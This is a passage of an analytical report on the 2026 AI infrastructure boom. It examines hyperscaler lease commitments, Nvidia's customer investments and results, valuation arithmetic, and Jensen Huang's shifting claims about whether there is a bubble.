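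Leases were a larger commitment than these bonds. Later in February, the credit-rating agency Moody's added up the lease commitments of Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle. *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a total of $969 billion at the end of 2025. That was twice the figure a year earlier, according to the bond-market magazine IFR (2026). Of the total, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet begun, and did not appear on the companies' balance sheets. That $662 billion equalled 113% of the companies' debt as Moody's measures it.

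The companies omitted the sum because, under American accounting rules, a tenant records a lease as a debt when the landlord hands over the building, and many of these data centres were unfinished. David Gonzales, one of the Moody's analysts, told Fortune that the companies had not avoided a liability and that the sum was "yet to be on the balance sheet". The sum was not secret either. Alphabet disclosed in a footnote that its share had risen from $23.9 billion to $42.6 billion in a single quarter. The payments are also spread over many years, up to 25 in some of Alphabet's leases, so the $662 billion is not due all at once.

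Moody's was more worried about what happens when the leases end. Data-centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but AI equipment lasts only four to six, so hyperscalers now ask for short leases with an option to renew. A landlord who has put up a specialised building for one tenant wants protection in case the tenant leaves. So the tenant often gives a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if the building is then worth less than an agreed amount.

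Suppose a landlord spends $10 billion on a data centre. A hyperscaler rents it for four years at $1 billion a year and guarantees that it will be worth $7 billion when the lease ends. The hyperscaler records a debt of a little under $4 billion when the lease starts. If the hyperscaler leaves after four years and the building is worth only $3 billion, it owes another $4 billion. It can keep both the renewal and the guarantee off its balance sheet if it judges renewal likely but not "reasonably certain". In practice, "reasonably certain" means a chance of more than 70%.

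Meta, for example, signed leases starting in 2029 with an initial commitment of about $12.3 billion and guaranteed up to $28 billion of value. It recorded no liability for the guarantee because it did not think a payout was probable. The leases appear to be for Hyperion, its Louisiana data-centre project, which Platformonomics values at $27 billion. Meta owns only 20% of the project, and its rent will count as a running cost, so Meta's capex understates what it has committed to AI.

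A payout on any one building may well be improbable, but many guarantees could fall due together, because data centres would lose value mainly if demand for AI disappointed. The hyperscalers' own income from AI would then be weak too. Moody's and its rival S&P disagreed about how seriously to take such deals.

### From $100 billion to $30 billion for OpenAI

Nvidia's critics were more suspicious of the money it gave its own customers. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion, and OpenAI would build data centres with at least 10 gigawatts of capacity, about what New York City uses at its peak. The money was to go round as follows:

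1. Nvidia buys OpenAI shares in stages, as each part of the capacity is installed.
2. OpenAI puts the cash towards data centres, which it builds itself or rents from cloud companies.
3. Whoever builds them buys Nvidia's systems.
4. Nvidia reports the sale as revenue and keeps the OpenAI shares as an asset.

The investment does not reduce Nvidia's reported revenue, because buying shares is not a cost of making chips. Under the plan, Nvidia would have invested $10 billion per gigawatt. Huang had told analysts in August 2025 that a gigawatt cost $50–60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. OpenAI and its partners would therefore have had to find at least another $40 billion per gigawatt elsewhere.

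Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI never became a contract. On 30 January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had broken down after some people inside Nvidia raised doubts (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says*, 2026). Huang had reportedly criticised OpenAI in private for a lack of business discipline. According to *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was 'never a commitment'* (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026), he told reporters in Taipei on 31 January that it was "nonsense" to say he was unhappy with OpenAI, and on 1 February that the $100 billion was "never a commitment". He still expected to make an investment in OpenAI that might be Nvidia's largest ever. Asked whether the first gigawatt was on schedule, he said it was up to OpenAI.

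Nvidia replaced the staged plan with an ordinary purchase of OpenAI shares. In early February, The Decoder (2026) reported that the investment would be about $20 billion, though the amount was not yet final. At the end of the month, OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round that included $30 billion from Nvidia. This deal was less circular than the September plan because Nvidia's payments no longer depended on OpenAI installing more chips, though OpenAI could still spend the money on Nvidia's chips.

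The smaller deal made Nvidia's sales look less artificial, but it was bad for Huang's argument. If the Journal's report was right, people at Nvidia had doubts about a company whose orders were supposed to help justify years of construction.

Nvidia had made a similar arrangement with Anthropic in November 2025. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which would run on Nvidia's systems. Wu and Lichtenberg mention a further $2 billion for CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out.

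### When an investment inflates demand

An investment in a customer can create a sale or pay for one that would have happened anyway. Suppose an AI company wants $10 billion of chips but has no cash. Nvidia buys $10 billion of new shares in the company, which spends all the money on Nvidia's chips.

If users will pay the company $15 billion over the life of the chips, after running costs, the deal only funds existing demand. Other investors would have provided the $10 billion, and Nvidia would have made the sale without investing in the company. If users will pay only $4 billion, no careful outsider would have put up the money, so the sale happened only because Nvidia financed it, and the whole $10 billion is inflated demand. Nvidia's accounts look the same in both cases when it delivers the chips.

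Nvidia need not lose money on the bad deal. It keeps about 75% of its revenue after the cost of making its products, so the chips cost it about $2.5 billion, and it has exchanged them for shares worth up to $4 billion. Instead, people who buy Nvidia's own shares because of the sale lose money. They see $7.5 billion of profit and may expect it every year. At 25 times earnings, that profit would add almost $190 billion to Nvidia's market value.

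When chips are in shortage and Nvidia can sell every one it makes, an order from a company it has funded mostly takes chips away from another buyer. Total sales barely change, although the competition for chips may keep prices high. Circular financing was therefore probably adding little to Nvidia's sales in February 2026. It would matter more once supply caught up, because Nvidia would then be tempted to fund buyers who could not raise money elsewhere.

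One way to tell the two cases apart is to check whether independent investors accept the same terms. For OpenAI's round, the evidence is mixed. Nvidia provided $30 billion of the $110 billion, and Amazon, which sells computing to OpenAI, promised another $50 billion. Only the remaining $30 billion, from the Japanese investment company SoftBank, came from an investor that was not also a major supplier.

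### Two customers in the order books

Cloud companies report an order book, the value of contracts they have signed but not yet fulfilled. Microsoft's was $627 billion in spring 2026, nearly double that of a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (2026). An order book that large seems to counter the worry that hyperscalers were building without customers.

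However, much of it came from the same two customers. A reader's comment under IEEE ComSoc's report on Huang, citing the Financial Times, put OpenAI and Anthropic at about half of the combined order books of Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. That figure is second-hand, but it fits Microsoft's disclosure in January that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion order book. OpenAI had therefore promised Microsoft alone about $280 billion, or about 14 times its annualised revenue of about $20 billion at the end of 2025.

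OpenAI could keep that promise if its revenue kept multiplying, or if investors kept covering the shortfall. A hyperscaler that builds for such a customer takes much the same risk as an investor in it. If OpenAI ran short of money, it would probably renegotiate, and the hyperscaler would have to find other customers for the machines.

The hyperscalers also held stakes in AI companies. Amazon (2026) reported in the spring that its first-quarter profit of $30.3 billion included a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its investments in Anthropic. The gain reflected a higher valuation of Anthropic and brought in no cash. Amazon's free cash flow over the previous 12 months had shrunk to $1.2 billion.

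Some of this business did not involve Nvidia's chips. Anthropic had committed to use up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, according to 24/7 Wall St. This made Nvidia slightly less exposed if Anthropic struggled, but it also meant Nvidia would miss out on some sales if Anthropic did well.

### Nvidia's reply and the case for spending

Nvidia had answered the charge of circular financing in its November memo to analysts, saying that its investments were small compared with its revenue and that the companies it backed raised most of their money from others. The sums had grown by February, but this answer was still partly convincing. The investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave came to as much as $42 billion, or 19% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026. Even that figure overstates their effect on Nvidia's revenue, because the companies would spend the money over several years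 and partly on salaries, electricity and rival chips.

Huang had already called the spending sustainable on CNBC. On Nvidia's earnings call on 25 February, he explained why he thought customers could keep paying. "I am confident in their cash flow growing," he said, as quoted by Gerut (2026) in *What AI bubble?*. He said that businesses had begun to use AI agents in earnest, and that "compute is revenues" in this new world because a cloud company without enough computing power could not produce the tokens those businesses wanted to buy.

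This holds only while a company is turning customers away, as does his remark on CNBC that doubling computing power would quadruple revenue. Cloud companies were turning customers away in February 2026, so Huang's reply was a good defence of that month's orders but a weaker one of leases that would start in 2029.

Amazon's accounts allow a rough test, because the company reports figures for its cloud business, AWS, separately. AWS spent about $53 billion on capex in 2024, and its sales rose by about $21 billion in 2025, or 40 cents for each dollar of capex. Since the equipment should last several years, that is a respectable return, even after running costs. AWS then spent $96.5 billion in 2025. To match that ratio, it would need to add about $39 billion of sales in 2026, an increase of 30%. Its growth was close to that rate, at 24% in the last quarter of 2025 and 28% in the first quarter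 of 2026. But Platformonomics suggested that AWS might spend more than $150 billion in 2026, and the same return on that would require growth of about 36% in 2027. Assuming a one-year lag between capex and sales is a simplification, and some of the growth came from Anthropic, which Amazon helped to fund.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, defended the plan by citing strong demand and said he expected a good long-term return. In *Amazon Earnings* (2026), the research firm Morningstar still judged the shares moderately undervalued after the $200 billion plan, which it thought had overshadowed good results. Sales had grown 14% in the quarter, and profit margins had widened slightly.

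Shareholders' reactions to the spending varied by company. Microsoft's shares had their worst fall in almost six years after its January results, because investors worried about how long its spending would take to pay off. Meta's rose more than 11% after it announced its plan, according to *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (Henderson, 2026). Meta had no cloud business to rent out its machines, but its advertising sales were already growing.

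### What fund managers thought

Bank of America surveys professional investors about markets every month. Its February survey ran from the 6th to the 12th, ending two days before Huang spoke to the Korea Economic Daily, and covered 162 people who managed $440 billion. About 35% said that companies were overinvesting, the highest share in two decades of data. Investors in the survey had said this in November 2025 for the first time in 20 years, according to Fortune (2025).

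*February 2026 Bank of America Global Fund Manager Survey* (atranicapital, 2026) describes the 35% as a net figure, meaning the share who saw too much investment minus the share who saw too little. If 10% said companies were investing too little, for example, 45% must have said too much. The answers covered companies in general, though AI was the obvious reason for concern.

The bank also asks respondents what they consider the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage. In February, 25% chose an AI bubble, the most common answer, followed by inflation at 20%. The figure for an AI bubble was 27% in January, but a two-point change means nothing with so few respondents. It also asks for the most likely source of a "systemic credit event", a crisis that spreads through lending. AI spending by the big technology companies received 30% of the answers, behind private equity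 and private credit at 43%.

The same investors were more optimistic overall than at any time since June 2021. *Global investors stay 'uber-bullish' but warn companies are overinvesting* (Masoni, 2026) reports that they held very little cash and expected strong profit growth. They had reconciled this optimism with their concern about overinvestment by buying assets other than technology shares. The share of managers holding more technology shares than their benchmark exceeded the share holding less by 19 percentage points in January and by 5 points in February. They now preferred that companies pay down debt and build cash reserves rather than increase capex.

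S&P Global (2026) surveyed just under 300 investors between 2 and 5 February and found a more cautious mood. Its index of their appetite for risk in American markets fell from 41% to 13% in a month, according to S&P Global's *US investor risk appetite weakens for 1st time in 5 months* (2026). This is compatible with Bank of America's result, because Bank of America surveys investors around the world, many of whom were moving money out of American shares.

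None of the February questions tested Huang's claim directly, but in May Bank of America asked, "Do you think that AI stocks are in a bubble?" *In It to Win It* (Hartnett and Shelekhin, 2026) reports that 50% said no and 40% said yes. Only 11% still named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk, as inflation had become the main worry. But 34% now thought hyperscalers' AI spending was the most likely source of a credit crisis, double the share in April.

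## 25 February to March 2026: Nvidia's results, orders and valuation

Eleven days after Huang's dinner in Santa Clara, Nvidia published its results for the quarter to 25 January. They were the first hard figures since his remark, and they strongly supported the claim that demand for AI chips was real, but Nvidia's shares fell the next day.

### Record sales and $95.2 billion of commitments

Nvidia (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $68.1 billion, 73% more than a year earlier and about $3 billion more than it had forecast in November. Its net income for fiscal 2026 was $120.1 billion, up 65%. It forecast revenue of $78 billion for the next quarter, while analysts had expected $72.6 billion on average, according to Singh (2026). In its forecast, Nvidia assumed no sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

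Net income for the quarter was $43 billion, including about $5.5 billion of pre-tax gains on shares Nvidia owned in other companies, such as Intel. Nvidia's adjusted profit, which excludes those gains and the cost of paying staff in shares, was $39.6 billion.

Oreskovic slightly overstated the five hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's revenue by putting it at more than half. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* attributes "slightly over 50%" of data-centre revenue to hyperscalers, which is a little under half of total revenue. In March, Huang said the top five made up 60% of the business but did not explain how he had counted. RTÉ's *Nvidia's quarterly results beat estimates but shares fall* reports that two customers accounted for 36% of the year's sales. Those two may be manufacturers that assemble servers for the hyperscalers, since Nvidia sells many of its chips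 through such companies. On any of these counts, a handful of companies could remove about half of Nvidia's sales by pausing their purchases.

Nvidia's supply commitments, which are mostly promises to buy components and manufacturing capacity, stood at $95.2 billion, according to the finance chief's commentary. Gerut notes that they were $50.3 billion three months earlier. At Nvidia's usual margin, making $78 billion of products a quarter would cost about $19.5 billion. The commitments therefore covered nearly five quarters of production at that rate, enough for about $380 billion of sales. Nvidia also held $21.4 billion of inventory, twice as much as a year before.

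This is better evidence of Huang's confidence than anything he told the Korea Economic Daily, because Nvidia stood to lose money if he was wrong. It doesn't prove he was right. Cisco was also sure of its customers when it ordered parts, and it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in 2001 when their orders disappeared.

Nvidia's cash flow statement shows that it spent $17.5 billion on stakes in private companies in fiscal 2026, up from $1.5 billion the year before. It spent $12.8 billion of that in the last quarter. The total equalled 8% of revenue for the year, and the last quarter's spending equalled 19% of that quarter's revenue. These investments are relevant to circular financing because some of the money, though not all, went to Nvidia's customers. Nvidia had also agreed to rent $27 billion of cloud computing over several years for its own research, presumably from companies that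 buy its chips.

### Why the shares fell

Nvidia's shares closed at a three-month high on the day of the results. They rose more than 2% early in evening trading, then gave back most of the gain. That evening, Semafor's *Nvidia’s strong earnings calm AI bubble fears for now* (2026) suggested that the results might calm nervous investors.

Nvidia's shares closed 5.5% lower the day after it reported results, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Nvidia’s AI boom tests investor patience as guidance questions grow*, which cites CNN. Crypto Briefing's *Nvidia shares slide 5% as AI spending concerns overshadow earnings beat* gives the closing price as $184.8. The company lost more than $250 billion of market value in a day.

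Nvidia's share price probably already reflected good results. Nguyen (2026), in *Why Nvidia's stock is falling despite a historic earnings beat*, points out that the hyperscalers had already announced larger budgets, and anyone who had read them could guess that Nvidia's sales would be high.

That explains why the shares did not jump, but most commentators attributed the drop to concerns beyond the coming year. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley, though optimistic himself, said the hyperscalers' free cash flow was "under significant pressure". J.P. Morgan's analysts blamed uncertainty about how much Nvidia's data-centre business could grow in 2027 after such large increases in its customers' budgets. Others mentioned competition, since Meta was buying from AMD and several hyperscalers were designing their own chips. Semafor's *Nvidia stock falls despite strong earnings* (2026) also cited doubts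 about sales to China.

Some shareholders also wanted more of the cash. Tim Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, asked on the earnings call whether Nvidia would return part of the $100 billion it was likely to generate that year. Kress replied that it wanted to keep investing in the AI ecosystem. Nvidia had returned $41.1 billion to shareholders in fiscal 2026, but only $4.1 billion in the last quarter, a third of the average for the other three. Investors who worried about circular financing had reason to dislike both Kress's answer and the lower payout.

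All of these explanations came after the event, and a one-day fall is weak evidence for any of them. Joshua Buchalter, an analyst at TD Cowen, wrote that shares in software companies had slumped as though AI would destroy their business, while shares in hardware makers seemed to be priced for a rapid decline in demand. These are hard to reconcile, because AI agents that replaced much of the world's software would need chips to run on. Both groups of shares could still be fairly priced if the agents needed few chips, or if Nvidia's rivals made the chips. But investors who were selling software companies for fear of AI evidently did not think AI was useless. With Nvidia, they doubted how long the spending would last and who would profit from it.

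### "Compute is revenues"

Huang answered those doubts on the call by saying that "compute is revenues". If he was right, more capex would bring more revenue, which would pay for more capex.

Huang reasoned that a cloud company without computing power has no tokens to sell. This shows that computing power is necessary for AI revenue, but his argument works only if it is also sufficient. Adding computing power won't increase revenue if customers don't want to buy more tokens.

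Suppose a cloud company rents out 100,000 GPUs around the clock at $3 an hour each, taking in $2.6 billion a year. It then buys another 100,000. If it had been turning away enough customers to fill them, its revenue doubles to $5.3 billion. If customers want only 20,000 more, and the surplus forces the price down to $2.50, it still takes in $2.6 billion but has a much larger bill for chips and buildings.

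Most cloud companies were still in the first position. When Stratechery asked Huang in March whether power or chips limited growth, he replied, "You couldn't double anything, really."

Huang gave an exception to his rule in the same interview. Asked who should buy the fast new Groq hardware, he said the extra expense was "not worth it" for a company where only a third of users pay. He recommended the hardware to businesses like Anthropic, whose customers would pay for more tokens. He also said that people had never paid for internet search, because information alone isn't worth enough to them, and that AI became worth paying for once it could do work such as programming. His equation therefore depended on agents continuing to do work that customers would pay for.

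The revenue also has to be large enough. Huang told Stratechery that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50–60 billion, of which $15–17 billion goes on land, power and the building. If the total is $55 billion and those items cost $16 billion, the equipment costs $39 billion. If the equipment lasts five years and the rest lasts 20, the owner must earn $8.6 billion a year after running costs to recover the money. A data centre that earns $5 billion a year is therefore a bad investment despite its large revenue.

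Huang also argued on the call that the world would need far more than $700 billion worth of computing capacity, because it had been spending $300–400 billion a year on classical computing and AI needed 1,000 times as much computation. At the same price per calculation, that much computation would cost about $350 trillion a year, roughly three times the output of the world economy. Nearly all of the increase must therefore come from cheaper computing, and total spending depends on how much cheaper it gets. The bill would be $700 billion if the price of a calculation fell by a factor of 500, but $175 billion, half of what the world spent before, if it fell by a factor of 2,000.

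Huang went further in his GTC keynote on 16 March. He said the computation needed for AI's work had grown 10,000-fold in two years and its usage perhaps 100-fold, so demand for computing had risen a million-fold. Over roughly the same period, Nvidia's yearly revenue grew 3.5-fold, from $60.9 billion to $215.9 billion. That is extraordinary growth for a company of its size, but it shows that growth in computation is a poor guide to growth in revenue.

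### Doubling every year

Extrapolating from Huang's confidence, Oreskovic calculated that the five hyperscalers would spend $2.8 trillion in 2028 and $5.6 trillion in 2029 if they doubled their capex every year after 2026. He suggested that people might remember Huang's remarks on the call as the peak of the bubble, unless the United States had just begun one of the greatest expansions in its history.

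Huang had not forecast this on the call, though he had talked on CNBC about AI companies "doubling" their investment for as long as customers kept paying. Nvidia's own forecast was lower, at $3–4 trillion a year worldwide by 2030, a level that five companies doubling their budgets would pass a year earlier.

The four largest companies could not pay for it from their operating cash flow, either. If that cash flow grew by 20% a year from its 2025 level, it would reach $1.2 trillion in 2029, less than a quarter of what Oreskovic's extrapolation requires. Lenders and shareholders would have to supply the rest, more than $4 trillion in a single year.

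The sum mainly shows how soon the doubling had to stop. Nvidia could stay very profitable without it, but its growth came from yearly increases in its customers' budgets. If the hyperscalers spent $700 billion in 2026 and the same every year afterwards, Nvidia's sales to them would stop growing unless it took a larger share of the money. Whether that would hurt shareholders depends on how much growth they had already paid for in the share price.

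### Forty times past profit

Nvidia was worth about $4.8 trillion when it reported its results. Its price-to-earnings ratio varied greatly depending on which year's profit was used. The last two rows of the table use estimates from Nguyen, who put the average forecast for 2027 profit at about $10 a share and said some investors hoped for $12 or more.

| Yearly profit used | Profit | Price-to-earnings ratio |
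|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $120 billion | 40 |
| Latest quarter times four | $172 billion | 28 |
| Latest quarter's adjusted profit times four | $158 billion | 30 |
| Average forecast for 2027 | $244 billion | 20 |
| Optimistic forecast for 2027 | $293 billion | 16 |

The ratio of 40 is high partly because it compares the current price with profits that were, on average, more than half a year old, at a company growing by over 60% a year. Multiplying the latest quarter's profit by four gives a more up-to-date annual figure without assuming further growth.

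Investors mostly used the forward price-to-earnings ratio. According to Singh, it was 24.5 on 26 February, down 29% from 34.6 on 29 October, when Nvidia's market value first reached $5 trillion. The market value fell by only about 9% in those four months, so the ratio must have fallen mainly because analysts raised their forecasts of the coming year's profit by nearly 30%.

Singh also gives forward ratios of 28.8 for AMD and 81.4 for Intel. Few people thought Intel had better prospects than Nvidia; its ratio was high because its expected profit was so small. The ratio can be a poor guide to a company's prospects when profits are unusually low or unusually high.

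### Cisco in 2000

Nvidia's valuation gives weak support to Burry's claim that the company was the Cisco of this boom. Cisco was worth about $550 billion at its peak in March 2000, roughly 200 times its profit over the previous year and more than 100 times the profit analysts expected. At 200 times its fiscal 2026 profit, Nvidia would have been worth $24 trillion.

Cisco's shareholders had therefore paid for decades of rapid growth, a price that even a successful Cisco was unlikely to justify. Nvidia's shareholders needed much less growth to justify the price they paid. This comparison is the best evidence in Huang's favour on whether share prices were fair, but he didn't use it in the February interview.

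But Cisco's shares lost almost 90% of their value for two reasons. Investors became willing to pay less for each dollar of profit, and the profit vanished, from $2.7 billion in fiscal 2000 to a loss of about $1 billion in fiscal 2001. Nvidia was less exposed than Cisco to the first, because its price-to-earnings ratio could not fall from 200 to 20. It was just as exposed to the second, because it too sold equipment to companies in the middle of a building boom.

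A chipmaker's profit can fall much faster than its sales. At the pace of its latest quarter, Nvidia would take in $273 billion a year, keep 75% of it after production costs, spend $27 billion on research and administration, and make an operating profit of $177 billion. If revenue fell by a third and competition cut the 75% to 60%, while spending on research and administration stayed the same, operating profit would fall to $82 billion, less than half as much. If the price-to-earnings ratio also halved, the shares would lose more than three-quarters of their value.

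### Why a modest ratio can mislead

American housebuilders show the danger. In 2005, near the top of the housing boom, many of their shares sold for less than ten times yearly profit, which made them among the cheapest on the market by that measure. Their profits depended on a rate of building that could not last. When that rate fell, they made heavy losses and their shares collapsed.

The same arithmetic applies to Nvidia. Suppose it earns $300 billion a year for the next five years, slightly more than the optimistic forecast for 2027, and could pay all of it out. Investors who require an 8% return should value those five years of profit at $1.2 trillion today, a quarter of the $4.8 trillion price. The rest depends on what Nvidia earns afterwards. In the table, profit changes in the sixth year and then grows by 3% a year forever.

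| Profit in the sixth year | Value of Nvidia today |
|---|---|
| $300 billion | $5.3 trillion |
| $200 billion | $3.9 trillion |
| $100 billion | $2.6 trillion |

At $4.8 trillion, a buyer pays 16 times the first year's profit in all three cases. The shares are a bargain in the first case and worth little more than half the price in the last. To justify $4.8 trillion, Nvidia would need to earn about $265 billion in the sixth year. Its quarterly results in 2026 could not show whether it would earn that much in the 2030s.

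A modest price-to-earnings ratio may also mean that investors already expect Nvidia's profits to fall, and so will pay only a lower multiple of today's. Richard Clode, a portfolio manager at Janus Henderson, told CNBC that the debate had moved from Nvidia's near-term results to "the sustainability of AI capex spending". If the share price already reflected an expected fall in profits, it could be fair even while the hyperscalers were building too much.

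### From $500 billion to $1 trillion

Three weeks later, at GTC, Huang said his earlier figure for Blackwell and Rubin had been $500 billion through the end of 2026, made up of purchase orders and "very high confidence demand". Now, he said, "I see through 2027. At least $1 trillion."

Many people heard this as a doubling of demand. Oreskovic (2026), in *The day tech stood still to watch the Jensen Huang show*, found from the chart on stage that both figures started in 2025. The first covers two years and the second covers three, so the new forecast added $500 billion, essentially for one more year. Huang also said he had given the earlier figure "last year at this time", but Axios dates it to October 2025, which fits his reference a moment later to Nvidia's autumn conference in Washington.

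Axios described the $1 trillion as revenue, while Semafor's *Nvidia expects $1 trillion in chip orders through 2027* (2026) and Goldman (2026), in *Nvidia just forecast $1 trillion in AI demand*, described it as orders. Huang's own sentence did not specify either. On its conference blog, Nvidia (2026) called it "revenue from 2025 through 2027". The next day Huang told reporters that the "revenue opportunity" would probably exceed $1 trillion, according to Nellis and Cherney (2026), in *Nvidia sales opportunity for Blackwell, Rubin chips more than $1 trillion*. They add that the estimate excluded networking chips and the new Groq processors.

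A purchase order commits a customer to buy, though the customer may be able to delay or cancel it. "Demand" can also include purchases that a customer has only said it is planning. Nvidia did not publish how much of the trillion dollars came from purchase orders and how much from planned purchases, so it is safest to read the figure as expected sales, partly backed by orders. The figure also included a year's worth of chips that Nvidia had already delivered and billed for.

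Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2026, excluding networking, was $162 billion. Some of that came from older Hopper chips, so the Blackwell part was smaller. Subtracting it from the $1 trillion total leaves at least $838 billion for the following eight quarters. That is an average of at least $105 billion a quarter, compared with $51 billion in the latest quarter.

| Period | Blackwell and Rubin sales implied | Growth |
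|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Up to $162 billion | |
| 2026 | About $338 billion | 109% |
| 2027 | About $500 billion | 48% |

The split between 2026 and 2027 assumes that the earlier $500 billion figure still held and that it also excluded networking. On those assumptions, Huang was predicting that sales would double in 2026 and grow more slowly, by about half, in 2027. His forecast partly answered J.P. Morgan's doubts about 2027, but only some of it was new. Stocktwits' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says $1 Trillion In Blackwell And Rubin Sales* reports that the bank thought the new figure implied at least $50–70 billion of extra data-centre revenue, presumably compared with existing forecasts. Huang told CNBC that he expected more orders before the end of 2027.

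Nvidia's customers also needed somewhere to put the chips. At about $35 billion of Nvidia equipment per gigawatt, $500 billion of sales in 2027 would need at least 14 gigawatts of new capacity. Huang told Stratechery that he wished, more than anything else, for land, power and buildings to be ready faster. Such delays could push sales beyond 2027 even if customers still wanted the chips.

Sales kept rising quickly over the next two quarters. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July, 18% more than in the previous quarter. That implies revenue of about $81.5 billion in the earlier quarter, above the February forecast of $78 billion. Data centres, including networking, brought in $89 billion of the July quarter's revenue. This was still below the average of $105 billion a quarter needed from Blackwell and Rubin alone to reach Huang's $1 trillion figure, so Nvidia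 had to exceed that average in the remaining quarters.

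## April to October 2026: how Huang qualified the claim

In February, Huang had denied that there was a bubble without saying whether one might form later. By July he accepted that one would form, and the dispute was then about when. He made most of these remarks while shares in AI companies were falling and reporters wanted his reaction.

Huang had little reason for doubt in the spring. In May, in a conversation published by the Milken Institute (2026), he said that GPUs Nvidia had sold four or five years earlier were "rising in price faster than good wine", and that buying one was "like investing in art". Rents for old chips were indeed rising. But art is an awkward comparison for somebody who denies a bubble. A GPU should be worth what it can earn before it becomes obsolete, whereas a painting earns nothing, so an investor in art depends on a later buyer paying more.

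### "Merely noise"

On 8 June, while Huang was in Seoul to announce deals with South Korean companies, the Kospi, the country's main share index, lost 8.3% and closed 15% below its peak of 2 June, according to Business Recorder's *South Korea's KOSPI craters over 8% as Fed fears spark tech rout* (2026). The fall had begun in the United States. The Deep Dive's *South Korea Halts KOSPI Trading After 8% Crash as Semiconductor Stocks Collapse* attributes it to an earnings report from the chip company Broadcom on 3 June, followed two days later by strong American jobs figures, which made investors fear higher interest rates. On the day of the jobs figures, Nvidia's shares fell 6.2% and an index of chip companies fell 10.3%, its worst day since March 2020.

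At a press conference with Chey, the SK chairman, Huang told investors that they should be "very happy" because they could now "buy at a discount", according to Herald Business. (The Star's *Huang* (2026), a garbled copy of a Bloomberg report, attributes this line to South Korea's president.) Later that day Huang called the previous week's events "merely noise".

Some evidence supported his view. The Kospi had risen 30.9% between the start of May and 4 June, according to Kiwoom Securities figures cited by Bloomingbit. Even after two days of heavy losses, it was about 13% higher than at the end of April. Interest rates can also move share prices without any news about AI. For example, if a share's payments grow by 3% a year and investors who require an 8% return value it at $100, those who require 9% would value it at about $83.

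Huang compared share prices with those of a few days earlier, which doesn't show whether the shares were selling for less than they were worth. A share worth $100 that falls from $180 to $155 is cheaper than it was but still overpriced.

The exchange had to halt trading again on 23 and 26 June, after American technology shares fell. A month later, at a dinner in San Francisco with South Korea's president, Huang was still predicting that the Kospi would recover, according to Financial News' *Jensen Huang Says KOSPI Will Rise Again* (2026).

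### "No, not for a while"

Chip shares fell hard in July too, this time because investors doubted that the hyperscalers could keep up their spending. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang denies the chip boom will go bust soon* (Ma, 2026) notes that even Alphabet had reported negative cash flow and that the technology giants were issuing more debt. Axios co-founder Mike Allen interviewed Huang that month in Fort Worth, Texas, at the opening of a new phase of a plant where Wistron makes systems for Nvidia.

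Allen asked whether the chip industry, with its long history of booms and busts, was due for a bust. "No, not for a while," Huang replied, as quoted in Axios' *Nvidia's Huang says no chip bust "for a while"* (2026). Ma reports that Huang also accepted that the bubble would burst some day. Wallstreetcn's undated summary of his argument describes the chance of a bubble as very low for at least the next five years.

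One of Huang's reasons was that "this time is different", because computing technology was changing and consumers were not driving the boom. Consumer demand for phones and PCs caused many earlier chip cycles, but not the bust of 2001, when telecoms companies and other businesses stopped buying network equipment. Businesses can cut capital spending at least as fast as households can put off buying a phone.

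Huang also said that the chip industry needed to become five to ten times larger. By Ma's account, this had to happen over the next decade, which works out to growth of 17–26% a year. If the industry doubled in each of the first two years, it would then need to grow by less than 3% a year for the other eight to reach five times its original size. Nvidia's sales were doubling every year, though it is only one part of the industry and could grow faster than the rest. Even so, Huang's forecast was consistent with a long slowdown afterwards.

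Huang returned to the timing in September, on a podcast hosted by New York Times columnist Ezra Klein. According to Wallstreetcn, he said supply would overtake demand again at some point, but not within the next two or three years. He expected a "digestion period" to follow rather than a permanent decline. This was a shorter guarantee than five years, although he may have had a mild surplus in mind rather than a bubble.

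Digestion would hurt Nvidia more than the users of AI. Suppose a cloud company has 1 million GPUs that last five years each. It must replace 200,000 a year, so if it is also adding 500,000 a year, it buys 700,000. If it stops expanding for a year, it buys only 200,000. Nvidia's sales to the company fall by 71%, even though the company still runs as many chips as before and its customers are just as satisfied.

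### How a shortage can end in a surplus

Huang's other reason in July was that Nvidia and its customers were short of chips, land, power and construction workers. Wallstreetcn's summary adds high-bandwidth memory to the list. "That constraint is good," he said, because it held the system back and gave the industry "plenty of time" to build.

This argument makes sense, because a company cannot waste money on a data centre that it has no electricity to run, and demand for AI has time to grow while the company waits for a grid connection. Shortages probably did prevent some bad investments in 2026. But they also encourage customers to order more than they need, which has hurt chipmakers before.

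Suppose ten cloud companies need 100,000 GPUs each, but their supplier can make only 500,000. If it divides them in proportion to orders, each company gets 50,000. A company can get a bigger share by ordering 200,000, so all ten do. Each still receives 50,000, but the supplier now has orders for 2 million GPUs. If it believes those orders and builds factories to match, it ends up with twice the capacity its customers need. The extra orders disappear as soon as GPUs become easy to get, because customers no longer have a reason to exaggerate.

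Nvidia has seen how quickly this can happen. In August 2021, when gamers and cryptocurrency miners were competing for its graphics cards, Huang guessed that supplies would stay tight for most of the following year. A year later, Nvidia had too many chips and its gaming revenue had fallen by a third. It took charges of about $1.3 billion, mainly for inventory it no longer expected to sell.

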